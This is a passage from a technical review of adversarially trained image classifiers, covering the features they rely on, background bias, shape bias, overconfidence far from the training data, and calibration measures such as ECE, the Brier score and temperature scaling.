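whenever the label changes, where Δ is the list of changes in the logits and ‖Δ‖ is its ℓ2 length. If the highest logits are 5 and 2, the gap is 3, and the logits must move by at least 3/√2, or about 2.12. So stability depends on the gap, which the user can read from the original output, and on how far the logits move. When they compared answers with similar gaps, the distance the logits moved predicted errors with a score of only 0.515, hardly better than chance.

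Stability did add information in some cases where confidence was misleading, such as photographs with added noise and images under attack. The comparison also used mild, untargeted changes, while premise 3 concerns the worst perturbation within a budget. A worst-case test could in principle detect errors that mild changes miss. But *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* links the logit gap to distance from the decision boundary, which suggests that in robust models this test would also largely duplicate the information in the logits.

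Kalita and Singh also found many stable errors on OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans, where the models' answers were much more consistent than accurate. Neither retraining the whole network nor training one from scratch on the scans fixed this. Part of the cause was that the official training and test sets contain different proportions of each diagnosis, so the models had learned the wrong proportions for the test set. Correcting for this removed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy. A clinic whose patients differ from those in the training data could have the same problem, and repeating each scan with slightly different brightness or noise would not reveal it.

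## Which features robust classifiers rely on

A network can keep its answers stable under attack only by relying on features that small perturbations can't reverse. If people recognize objects by the same features, such as a cat's ears rather than the carpet under it, then a robust classifier would tend to give correct answers for the right reasons. Its accuracy should also carry over to new conditions, as premise 5 requires, because a cat still has the same ears when it moves to a different room.

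### Brittle features that predict the class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give the best-known argument for this view. They attribute adversarial vulnerability to "non-robust features". These are patterns in the data that predict the class well but that people can't make sense of and small perturbations can reverse. Their main experiment tests whether such patterns carry real information about the class. For a photograph of a dog, it goes like this:

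1. Pick another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Use PGD to change the photograph slightly until a network with standard training labels it "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the altered photograph with the label "cat", and repeat this for the other training images.
4. Train a new network on this collection in the standard way.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

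The labels in this collection look random to a person, but the new network learned to classify ordinary photographs well. Only the perturbation connected an altered photograph of a dog with the label "cat", so the perturbation must have contained something that real photographs of cats also contain.

In a second version, every image of one class gets the same new label, so all dog images might be labeled "cat". A network that learned the visible features from this collection would call real dogs "cat" and fail the test, so a network can do well only by using the brittle features.

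Ilyas and colleagues also made a set of training images that kept only the features a robust network used. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that this was their only training set that gave a network any real robustness under standard training. A network's robustness therefore seems to depend partly on which features its training images contain.

These results support the explanation, described by Freiesleben and Grote, that a classifier's ordinary answers depend partly on the same patterns that attackers exploit.

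Two later papers question parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether brittle features are useful in the same way as ordinary ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial images exploit only a blind spot in one network's weights, not any feature of the data. Such an attack is little evidence of what the network bases its other answers on.

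A robust feature can also be the wrong one to rely on, because it may not belong to the object being classified. Robust training discourages classifiers from using features that a small perturbation can reverse, even when those features belong to the object. The fine texture of a cat's fur is one example, since faint noise may be enough to disguise it. Robust training does not discourage a classifier from using the green field around a cow to identify the cow, because no small perturbation can remove the field.

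### Recognisable changes

Attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that people can recognise. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, study this with counterfactual images, which show how a photograph would have to change for the classifier to favour another class. For an image x, a target class t and an ℓ2 budget ε, the counterfactual is the image z that solves

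max p_t(z), with ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε,

where p_t is the classifier's probability for class t. They search for it with 500 steps of Auto-PGD.

With a standard network, the search quickly reaches very high confidence but adds only fine-grained noise to the image. With robust networks trained on CIFAR-10, it adds pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. These features already appear within a distance of 1.0 of the original image, so Augustin and colleagues doubt that training should enforce robustness beyond that distance.

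Attacks on Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model sometimes led people to choose the same wrong class as the network, which is hard to explain unless both rely on some of the same features.

A counterfactual image shows only which changes are enough to raise the classifier's confidence in a class. Changing an image to raise a network's confidence in "duck" might add a bill, even if the network still depends heavily on the pond when it classifies ordinary images. Recognisable changes don't prove robustness either. Ensemble Everything Everywhere produced them too, but stronger attacks later broke its defence.

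### Shape and texture

A network can recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur. To find out which it uses, researchers create images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured shape bias and eight other properties of 326 published ImageNet models. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, they compared 11 adversarially trained networks with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture. Shape bias averaged 0.29 in the standard networks and 0.72 in the adversarially trained ones.

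This is a large shift toward human vision, but the measure ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that classified 180 of 1,000 images by shape, 70 by texture and 750 as some other class would also score 0.72. Hesse and colleagues add that a higher shape bias isn't always better, because some tasks depend on texture. The robustly trained networks that Reznik and colleagues tested also often labeled images differently than people did.

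### Why robust training can favour the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make networks rely more on backgrounds. They call a feature "core" if it determines the label and "spurious" if it only tends to occur with the label.

Their mathematical model predicts a number Y, which is a weighted sum of core features plus some noise. The predictor also sees spurious features that are correlated with the core ones. Without an attacker, the best predictor gives the spurious features no weight. With an attacker, its expected loss is

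L(θ) = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where θ is the list of weights, σ² is the ordinary squared error, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ about 0.36. The term ε‖θ‖_q is the furthest an attacker can move the prediction. The norm q depends on the attacker's norm. It is the largest single weight against an ℓ1 attacker, the ℓ2 norm of the weights against an ℓ2 attacker, and the sum of the absolute weights against an ℓ∞ attacker. Adversarial training therefore accepts some extra ordinary error if this makes the weights smaller in the relevant norm.

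Suppose that one core number and one spurious number both equal the target throughout the training data. A predictor will then fit the training data exactly whether it puts all its weight on the core number or half on each. The table shows how far an attacker can move each prediction.

| Attacker's norm | Core only, weights (1, 0) | Shared, weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε | 0.5ε |
| ℓ2 | ε | 0.71ε |
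| ℓ∞ | ε | ε |

Sharing the weight between two numbers helps against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers because they have to spread their budget over both. It doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change both numbers by the full budget at once.

This changes if the spurious number has a larger scale. If it is three times the target, a weight of 0.17 contributes as much to the prediction as 0.5 did before. The weights then add up to 0.67, so an ℓ∞ attacker can move the shared prediction by only 0.67ε. Robust training with an ℓ∞ budget can therefore favour a spurious feature if its variation is large relative to the budget.

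Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Reliance on the spurious features rose with the budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 training, but under ℓ∞ training it appeared only when they scaled those features up. Predictors that used all the features degraded more than those limited to core features when the correlation between core and spurious features no longer held.

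The model is linear and has separate inputs for core and spurious features. Backgrounds roughly fit this separation because they occupy different pixels from the object. An object's own colour can also be a spurious feature, but it doesn't fit because it occupies the same pixels as the object.

### Tests on photographs

Moayeri and colleagues tested the argument on images by comparing 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with standard ones. The robust networks were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, half trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and half with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

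The ImageNet-9 test sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background. The background comes from another image of the same class in one version and from an image of a random class in the other. The difference in accuracy between the two versions, called the background gap, would be zero for a network that ignored backgrounds.

The other test, Waterbirds, uses images of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The network classifies each bird as a landbird or a waterbird, and in training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. The gap here is the difference in accuracy between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. For this test, the researchers retrained only the last layer of each network.

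| Test | ℓ2-trained networks with a larger gap than standard | ℓ∞-trained networks with a larger gap than standard |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The gaps tended to grow with the training budget. On ImageNet-9, the ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when backgrounds came from random classes, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. This is an extreme case, because that budget also lowered the network's clean ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%. For ℓ∞ training, the counts were five and six out of ten, which suggests no consistent effect across budgets.

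A third comparison used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Robust networks kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than standard networks did. On images with added noise or blur, which affect object and background alike, both kept about the same share. This suggests that robust networks struggle more with changes in background, rotation or viewpoint, though ObjectNet alone can't separate the effect of background from that of the other two.

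Moayeri and colleagues also added noise separately to objects and to their surroundings and compared how much accuracy fell. After ℓ2 training, networks were relatively less sensitive to noise on the object. After ℓ∞ training, this was true on a ten-class dataset but not on one with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They suggest that with 1,000 classes, a smaller change to the background is enough to make it typical of another class. Background features would then have a smaller scale, and under the linear model, ℓ∞ training would favour them less.

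Spurious features can even make a network more robust. In another experiment, the team tinted most CIFAR-10 images from five of the classes red and most from the other five green, then used standard training. The test images had the same tints. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate, and their advantage was up to four times as large under attack as without one. The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps, while attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually limited to eight steps and so could hardly disguise it.

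In these tests, robust accuracy goes up because the network uses a feature unrelated to the object. The same could happen with the Covid classifier, since the space above a patient's shoulders is easy to see and a small perturbation can't fill it in.

### When robust training reduces reliance on spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues noticed that some ℓ∞-trained networks relied less on backgrounds than their standard counterparts. The researchers' theory couldn't explain this. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes conditions under which it can happen at a small perturbation budget.

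They studied linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. Each feature forms two overlapping clusters, and its separability measures how far apart the clusters are relative to their spread. To simplify the math, they replaced adversarial training with a two-stage version. They trained a classifier, perturbed the data once to fool it, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then compared the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature was no longer linked to the class.

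With a budget of 0.01, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the new data across a wide range of separabilities when the spurious feature matched the class only moderately often in training. When it matched almost always, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was easier to separate, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations could reduce accuracy. The ℓ2 perturbations produced no consistent gains.

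Simulations with ordinary adversarial training gave the same pattern. But all the data were synthetic, and the perturbation budget was only a hundredth of each feature's standard deviation, so the paper shows that an improvement is possible but not how large it would be for photographs. To apply the result, a user would need to know how separable the core and spurious features are in her images, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure in real data.

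### Eleven matched pairs

Hesse and colleagues tested more modern networks than Moayeri and colleagues did. The table shows the averages for the 11 adversarially trained networks and their standard counterparts. The last column gives the level at which the difference was significant in a t-test, and a dash means it was not significant even at the loose threshold of 0.2.

| Property | Standard | Adversarially trained | Significance |
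|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 | p < 0.05 |
| Robustness to attacks | 0.12 | 0.52 | p < 0.05 |
| Robustness to corruptions | 0.66 | 0.62 | – |
| Robustness to new domains | 0.60 | 0.63 | – |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 | p < 0.1 |
| Object focus | 0.94 | 0.93 | – |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 | p < 0.05 |

Calibration error also tended to rise. The fall in class balance means that the networks' accuracy and confidence varied more from class to class.

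Object focus is 1 minus the background gap on ImageNet-9, so the average gap rose from about 6 points to 7, which could easily be chance. This doesn't contradict Moayeri and colleagues, because their clearest results came from ℓ2 training, while most of the robust networks here came from Singh and colleagues or Liu and colleagues, who worked with ℓ∞ attacks. With only 11 pairs, the test could also miss a small effect, but it gives no sign that robust training made these networks rely more on the object. Shape bias still more than doubled, so a network can rely much more on shape without relying less on the background.

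Hesse and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to new domains, which they measured with drawings, sketches, silhouettes and other unusual renderings of ImageNet classes. Their test supports this only weakly, partly because their score divides accuracy in the new domains by clean accuracy. Multiplying the average scores by the average clean accuracies gives an accuracy in the new domains of roughly 49% for the standard networks and 47% for the robust ones. A user who needs correct answers on sketches would probably gain nothing from the robust network.

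Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions or to new domains. Liu and colleagues had reported a positive correlation, and Hesse and colleagues also found one when they looked only at a selection of models similar to Liu's (0.65 for corruptions and 0.69 for new domains). Among convolutional networks in the full collection, however, both correlations were negative. The lack of an overall correlation fits Taori and colleagues' earlier results on photographs from new sources.

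Other kinds of training did more to improve robustness to new domains. In 25 pairs, networks that first learned from unlabeled images and then trained fully on ImageNet improved significantly on standard networks in accuracy (0.81 to 0.84), object focus (0.93 to 0.95) and robustness to new domains (0.58 to 0.73). Vision-language models, which learn from captioned images, show that a network can perform well on new domains and still be easy to attack. They scored 1.00 on new domains, compared with 0.56 for their standard counterparts, but 0.10 on robustness to attacks, compared with 0.18. Much of their advantage on new domains may come from training data that already included drawings and sketches.

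### Confidence far from the training images

A classifier may also receive images that show none of its classes. A CIFAR-10 network has to assign a photograph of a teapot to one of its ten classes, ideally with low confidence. As Augustin and colleagues note, Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that ReLU networks become overconfident far from their training data.

A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. As long as no ReLU switches between outputting zero and passing its input on, every logit is a linear function of the image. If we start at some image and keep moving in one direction, the ReLUs eventually stop switching, and each logit then changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class's logit exceeds all the others by a margin that grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 100%.

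For example, suppose a classifier has two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 2 for each unit of distance. The confidence is 88% when the gap is 2 and 99.995% when the gap is 10, even though the input looks less and less like anything in the training set.

Training near the data doesn't prevent this, because it sets the logits only on and around the training images. Far away, confidence would stay low only if the leading logits rose at exactly the same rate in every direction, and nothing in the usual loss rewards that. Adversarial training extends the trained region around each image by the perturbation budget, which is tiny by comparison. A common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, while the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is about 55. (Pixel values have limits, so a real image can't be infinitely far away, and the theorem doesn't say how confident a network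 will be on any particular photograph.)

Stability does not protect against errors on inputs unlike the training data. In the toy classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the point (3, 1) is at ℓ2 distance 1.6 from the boundary. The point (30, 10), ten times as far from the origin, has a score of 125 and is at distance 25. If the training data were all near (3, 1), the classifier would be more confident about the unfamiliar point (30, 10), and its prediction there would have a much larger certified radius.

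### Training on unfamiliar images

Augustin and colleagues proposed a training method, RATIO, that also attacks images from outside the classifier's classes. Its loss is

E_in[ max L(y, p(z)) ] + λ · E_out[ max L(u, p(z)) ],

where p(z) is the list of probabilities for a perturbed image z. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. In the second, the images come from a large general collection, and u gives every class the same probability, which is 10% for CIFAR-10. The attacker searches around each unfamiliar image for the perturbation that takes the network furthest from this even spread, and training pushes the confidence there back down. The factor λ sets the weight of the second term.

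The table compares three CIFAR-10 networks. The detection score is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is chance. In the last column, an attacker may change each unfamiliar image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.0 to raise the network's confidence. The unfamiliar test images came from datasets not used in training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ2 0.5) | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | Detection score | Detection score under attack |
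|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial (ℓ2 0.25) | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| RATIO (ℓ2 0.25) | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

Adversarial training alone lowered confidence on unfamiliar images only slightly, and its detection score was a little worse than the standard network's. RATIO lowered confidence much further and kept most of its detection ability under attack. It also improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 points. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training with attacks on unfamiliar images teaches the network to ignore irrelevant features, and that the extra images reduce overfitting. A smaller network trained with attacks only on unfamiliar images still had 52.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which supports the first explanation.

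The improvement depends on having suitable unfamiliar images to train on. A RATIO network still uses ReLUs, so Hein and colleagues' result applies to it in regions that neither set of training images covers. The scores under attack are also only upper bounds. On CIFAR-100, attacks lowered RATIO's detection score from 86.9% to 54.5%, which is hardly better than chance.

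## Calibration of robust classifiers on unperturbed images

Premise 4 of the argument for trust requires a classifier's confidence to match how often its answers are correct. A user who knows that an answer is stable still has to decide whether to act on it. She may want to be 99% sure before starting a treatment but only 70% sure before ordering another test. Adversarial training usually lowers a network's confidence, which improves calibration only if the network was overconfident.

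### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence level z, a share z of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into groups with similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and the bars mean that only the size of the gap counts.

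Suppose a classifier labels ten images with 90% confidence and gets eight right, and labels another ten with 60% confidence and gets seven right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points in each group, and each group has half the images, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, or 10%. The classifier is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so comparing only those two figures would miss the miscalibration. The difference between average confidence and accuracy is never larger than the ECE.

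The result depends on how researchers form the groups. Groups of equal width, such as 80% to 90% confidence, can contain very few answers, and their measured accuracy then depends mostly on chance. Emde and colleagues therefore also use groups with equal numbers of answers. With either method, the ECE can hide differences between classes, because a classifier that is overconfident about deer and underconfident about trucks may look calibrated overall.

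A low ECE also doesn't mean the confidence is informative. If the classifier in the example reported 75% for all 20 answers, its ECE would be zero, but the user couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be right. The classifier that always answers "cat" is calibrated too, if it reports 10%. The Brier score takes this into account. In the version Emde and colleagues use, it is the average of (c − z)², where z is the confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

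The 20 answers have a Brier score of 0.195. Setting the two confidence levels to the true accuracies, 80% and 70%, lowers the score to 0.185. Reporting 75% for every answer gives 0.1875. Both changes bring the ECE to zero, but the Brier score is lower when the confidence levels separate the two groups. The Brier score depends on both calibration and this separation, so a poor score doesn't show which of the two caused it.

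### Robustness doesn't determine calibration

Suppose we divide all of a network's logits by the same positive number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the confidence at T = 1 is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. A temperature of 0.5 changes the logits to 4 and 0, which raises the confidence to 98%. A temperature of 2 changes them to 1 and 0, which lowers it to 73%.

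Dividing the logits by T, like doubling them, leaves every label and the decision boundary unchanged, so the true robust accuracy stays the same. But the confidence changes with T. As T approaches zero, the confidence approaches 100% on every image without a tie for the largest logit, and as T grows, the probabilities approach an even spread over the classes.

The MeanSparse network with the record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has 93.6% clean accuracy. Changing its temperature would change its ECE but not its robustness. At a temperature close to zero, its confidence would be close to 100% on every image and about 6.4% of its answers would be wrong, so its ECE would be about 6.4%. At a very high temperature, its confidence would be about 10% and its ECE about 83.6%.

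A fragile network can also be perfectly calibrated. One network with standard training in *PRBench* classified 94.85% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and none of them under AutoAttack. If it kept its labels but reported 94.85% confidence in every answer and divided the rest equally among the other nine classes, its ECE on those images would be zero, but AutoAttack's altered images would still fool it. The same change would make the MeanSparse network calibrated at 93.6%, so a network can be calibrated or not whether it is robust or fragile.

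This settles the logical question but leaves an empirical one, because the usual ways of training might still make robustness and calibration go together.

### Images near the boundary

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked for such a connection within individual networks. They used three networks with standard training: a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10 (91.4% accurate), a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 (79.2%) and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet (77.7%). For each unaltered test image, they used an attack to search for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make the network label it differently. They ranked the images by the size of this change, divided them into ten equal groups, and measured accuracy, average confidence and ECE in each.

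Accuracy and confidence both rose with distance from the boundary, and confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was generally largest for the images that were easiest to attack, and the ECE was close to zero for the hardest. The general trend also held on ImageNet, but the images nearest the boundary were fairly well calibrated there. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

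The overconfidence near the boundary is surprising because the two leading classes tie on the boundary, so confidence there can't exceed 50%. If a network is 90% confident about an image very close to the boundary, its confidence must fall steeply over a tiny distance. Far from the boundary, the low ECE may be partly a ceiling effect, because when nearly all the answers in a group are correct, a network has almost no room to be overconfident.

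The rise in accuracy supports premise 3, because in these networks the answers that were harder to change were also more often right. But confidence rose as well, and Qin and colleagues didn't compare images that had the same confidence but different distances from the boundary. Their groups therefore don't show whether knowing the distance would help a user who already knows the confidence. Kalita and Singh's results give some reason to doubt that it would.

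Qin and colleagues also trained each network five times and found that the predicted probabilities varied much more between runs for images near the boundary. The confidence a user sees for such an image might have been different if the same network had been trained again.

### Softer labels for fragile images

Qin and colleagues used their finding to improve label smoothing, a training technique that lowers the target probability for the correct class from 100%. With Z classes and a smoothing factor ε, the target is 1 − ε + ε/Z for the correct class and ε/Z for each other class. For ten classes and a factor of 0.1, these targets are 91% and 1%. Ordinary label smoothing uses the same factor for every image.

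Their method, AR-AdaLS, sorts the training images into groups by how easy they are to attack and gives each group its own factor. It starts with no smoothing. It then repeatedly measures confidence and accuracy on a separate set of images, which it has sorted in the same way, and adjusts the target for the correct class:

new target = old target − α · (confidence − accuracy),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. If confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points in the most fragile group and α is 0.5, the target for that group falls from 100% to 95%. A group whose confidence matches its accuracy keeps its target.

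Sorting the training images by confidence instead wouldn't work, because a network can become almost 100% confident about all the images it has trained on. The attacks require extra computation, so Qin and colleagues usually measured each image's robustness once, on a standard network with the same architecture. They report that AR-AdaLS improved calibration more than earlier kinds of label smoothing on all three datasets, particularly on images that differed from the training data. It also made the probabilities vary less between training runs.

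AR-AdaLS uses attacks to choose which labels to soften, but it doesn't train the network to resist those attacks. Its success is therefore no evidence that making a network robust would improve its calibration. Comparing images within one network doesn't provide that evidence either. Suppose a standard network has an ECE of 10% on the half of the images nearest the boundary and zero on the other half, while a robust network has 25% and 15%. Both networks are better calibrated on the images further from the boundary, but the robust network is worse than the standard one on both halves.

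### Confidence on errors

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared each of 71 robust models from RobustBench with a network of the same architecture trained without robust training. They measured average confidence on wrong answers, which they call overconfidence. The robust models had consistently lower confidence on wrong answers, even on unaltered images, and tended to have lower confidence on correct answers too.

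The pairs differ in more than robust training. Some of the robust models used additional training images, while the standard CIFAR networks used none. One standard WideResNet-70-16 reached only 87.91% clean accuracy, while a robust model with the same architecture reached 91.10%. Still, the difference in confidence on errors appeared across many architectures and training methods, so the additional images are unlikely to explain all of it.

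Architecture can also lower a network's confidence without making it robust. Two designs, one that normalises its internal features and one that combines three pretrained networks, had unusually low confidence with and without adversarial training. They were less confident in both correct and wrong answers, and Grabinski and colleagues note that this didn't necessarily make them better calibrated.

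Low confidence on errors is useful only if confidence on correct answers is higher, because a high temperature can lower both. The table shows how well confidence separated right from wrong answers on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. As in Kalita and Singh's comparison, a score of 0.5 means separation no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Architecture | Training and components | Separation score |
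|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Standard | 0.896 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial, frequency low-cut pooling | 0.890 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial, usual pooling | 0.852 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 0.933 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, learned activation function | 0.897 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, ReLU | 0.885 |

The standard network had the highest score in both architectures for using confidence to tell errors from correct predictions. Averaged over all their CIFAR models, Grabinski and colleagues found robust and standard networks about equally good at this on unaltered images. The robust networks' lower confidence on errors therefore didn't make those errors easier to pick out.

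Among the adversarially trained networks in the table, those with a modified component were better calibrated. The network with frequency low-cut pooling, which removes fine patterns before downsampling, was highly confident when correct and less confident when wrong. Ten networks trained with different random seeds showed the same pattern. The learned activation function had a similar but smaller effect. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of either component, because the networks come from different papers with different training methods. The evidence on activation functions also comes from a single model, and the team describes this evidence as sparse. Both components made only a marginal difference on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images.

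### An ECE that can't be an ordinary ECE

Grabinski and colleagues also report a mean ECE of 0.67 for standard networks and 0.19 for robust ones on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The first figure can't be an ordinary ECE, so robust training may not improve calibration as much as the difference seems to show.

If a network is overconfident in every group, each gap is confidence minus accuracy, so the ECE is its average confidence minus its overall accuracy. Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE can't exceed the error rate. Most of the standard networks were about 95% accurate and, according to the team, highly overconfident, so their ordinary ECE should be at most about 0.05.

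The likely source of the difference is the formula. Grabinski and colleagues define a family of calibration errors,

ECE_p = ( E[ |confidence − accuracy|^p ] )^(1/p),

where accuracy means the share of correct answers at that confidence. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary ECE. As p increases, the largest gaps count for more, so a few very overconfident answers could produce a value as high as 0.67. The definition leaves p open, so the two figures can't be compared with ordinary ECEs from other papers.

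### Calibration error on unaltered images

Other studies used measures that are easier to interpret. Emde and colleagues compared standard and adversarial training for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues tried to reproduce the earlier ImageNet result on a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet, then made a broader comparison with their 11 matched pairs. The table shows the calibration errors on unaltered images.

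| Source | Networks | Measure | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emde and colleagues | CIFAR-10, one pair | ECE, equal-sized groups | 3.06% | 20.69% |
| Emde and colleagues | ImageNet, one pair | ECE, equal-sized groups | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| Hesse and colleagues | ImageNet, three ResNet designs | ECE | 27.22% | 8.76% |
| Hesse and colleagues | ImageNet, 11 pairs | Combined error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

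Adversarial training gives a lower ECE only for the three ResNet designs. Their average for the robust networks, 8.76%, is close to the 9.03% that Emde and colleagues found, so the disagreement is about the standard networks, whose average of 27.22% looks too high. The standard ResNet-50 in Hesse and colleagues' collection is 76% accurate, so if it is overconfident, its ECE can't exceed 24%. The same paper reports an ECE of 5% for a larger ResNet, which is much closer to Emde and colleagues' 3.70%. If the standard average were 4% or 5%, standard training would have the lower ECE. The reproduction is therefore weak support for the claim that robust training improves calibration.

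The broader comparison covers newer architectures, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers. Its combined error is the geometric mean of the ECE and a second measure, which also counts the probabilities of classes the network didn't choose. Almost all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes get a probability near zero on any image, so the second measure is tiny. For example, an ECE of 5% and a second error of 0.05% combine to 0.005. A user therefore can't treat the values in the table as percentages to apply to her confidence.

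The combined error was about 21% higher in the adversarially trained networks, but the difference was significant only at the loose threshold of p < 0.2. A difference this large could easily arise by chance with 11 pairs. Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration. Their results count against the view that robust networks are generally better calibrated, but don't establish that they are generally worse calibrated.

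Emde and colleagues found much larger differences, but in only two pairs of networks. The size of the effect probably depends a lot on the architecture, the dataset and the training method.

### Too little confidence

The ECE doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, but Emde and colleagues' experiments with attacks on confidence suggest that their robust networks were underconfident. When the researchers altered images to raise the robust ImageNet network's confidence in the answers it already gave, its ECE fell from 9.03% to 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of attack lowered the robust network's ECE from 20.69% to 11.92%. Because the attacks raised confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, they could improve calibration only if the original confidence was mostly too low.

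Underconfidence explains how a robust network can have lower confidence on errors and still be worse calibrated. Suppose a standard network is 95% accurate, with an average confidence of 98% on correct answers and 80% on errors. Its overall confidence is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80%, or 97.1%, which is 2.1 points above its accuracy. Suppose a robust network is 84% accurate, with an average confidence of 68% on correct answers and 45% on errors. Its overall confidence is 64.3%, which is 19.7 points below its accuracy. The robust network is less confident on its errors, but its ECE is higher, at 19.7% or more.

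In general,

average confidence − accuracy = o · P(wrong) − u · P(correct),

where o is confidence on errors and u is the average shortfall from 100% on correct answers. Grabinski and colleagues use the size of this difference as a lower bound on the ECE. In the example, the robust network's errors contribute 0.45 × 0.16, or 7.2 points, while its correct answers contribute 0.32 × 0.84, or 26.9 points in the other direction. Accurate networks give many more correct answers than wrong ones, so excessive caution about correct answers can easily outweigh any improvement on the errors.

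Adversarial training plausibly causes this underconfidence because it calculates the loss on attacked images. If a network can classify only 60% of those correctly, confidence of about 60% gives a lower loss than near-certainty. Robust training also discourages the output from changing sharply between an image and its perturbed versions, so confidence stays low on the unaltered image, even though the network classifies such images correctly much more often. If this explanation is right, the network's confidence matches its accuracy better on the attacked images it trained on than on the photographs that most users would give it.

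Underconfidence weakens the argument for trust less than overconfidence does. A user who needs to be 90% sure can safely act on an answer with 90% confidence if more than 90% of such answers are correct. Premise 4 could therefore require only that confidence doesn't exceed accuracy. But underconfidence would still lead users to reject many correct answers. If the network reported 68% confidence for answers that were right 95% of the time, a physician with a 90% threshold would have to check all of them herself. A network whose average confidence is below its accuracy can also be overconfident in some groups of answers.

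### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues described in 2017, adjusts a network's confidence after training. Researchers choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled images the network hasn't trained on. This temperature is usually above 1 for an overconfident network and below 1 for an underconfident one.

Suppose a robust two-class network gives logits of 1 and 0, and so 73% confidence, on a group of images that it classifies correctly 88% of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 doubles them and raises the confidence to 88%. The predicted labels and the decision boundary don't change, so accuracy and robustness stay the same.

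A single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration, because it raises or lowers all confidence levels together. The classifier in the first example was right on 80% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence and on 70% of those it gave with 60% confidence, so the first level should fall and the second should rise. With two classes, a temperature of 2 would lower them to 75% and 55%, which overcorrects the first and makes the second worse. A temperature below 1 would raise both, which makes the first worse.

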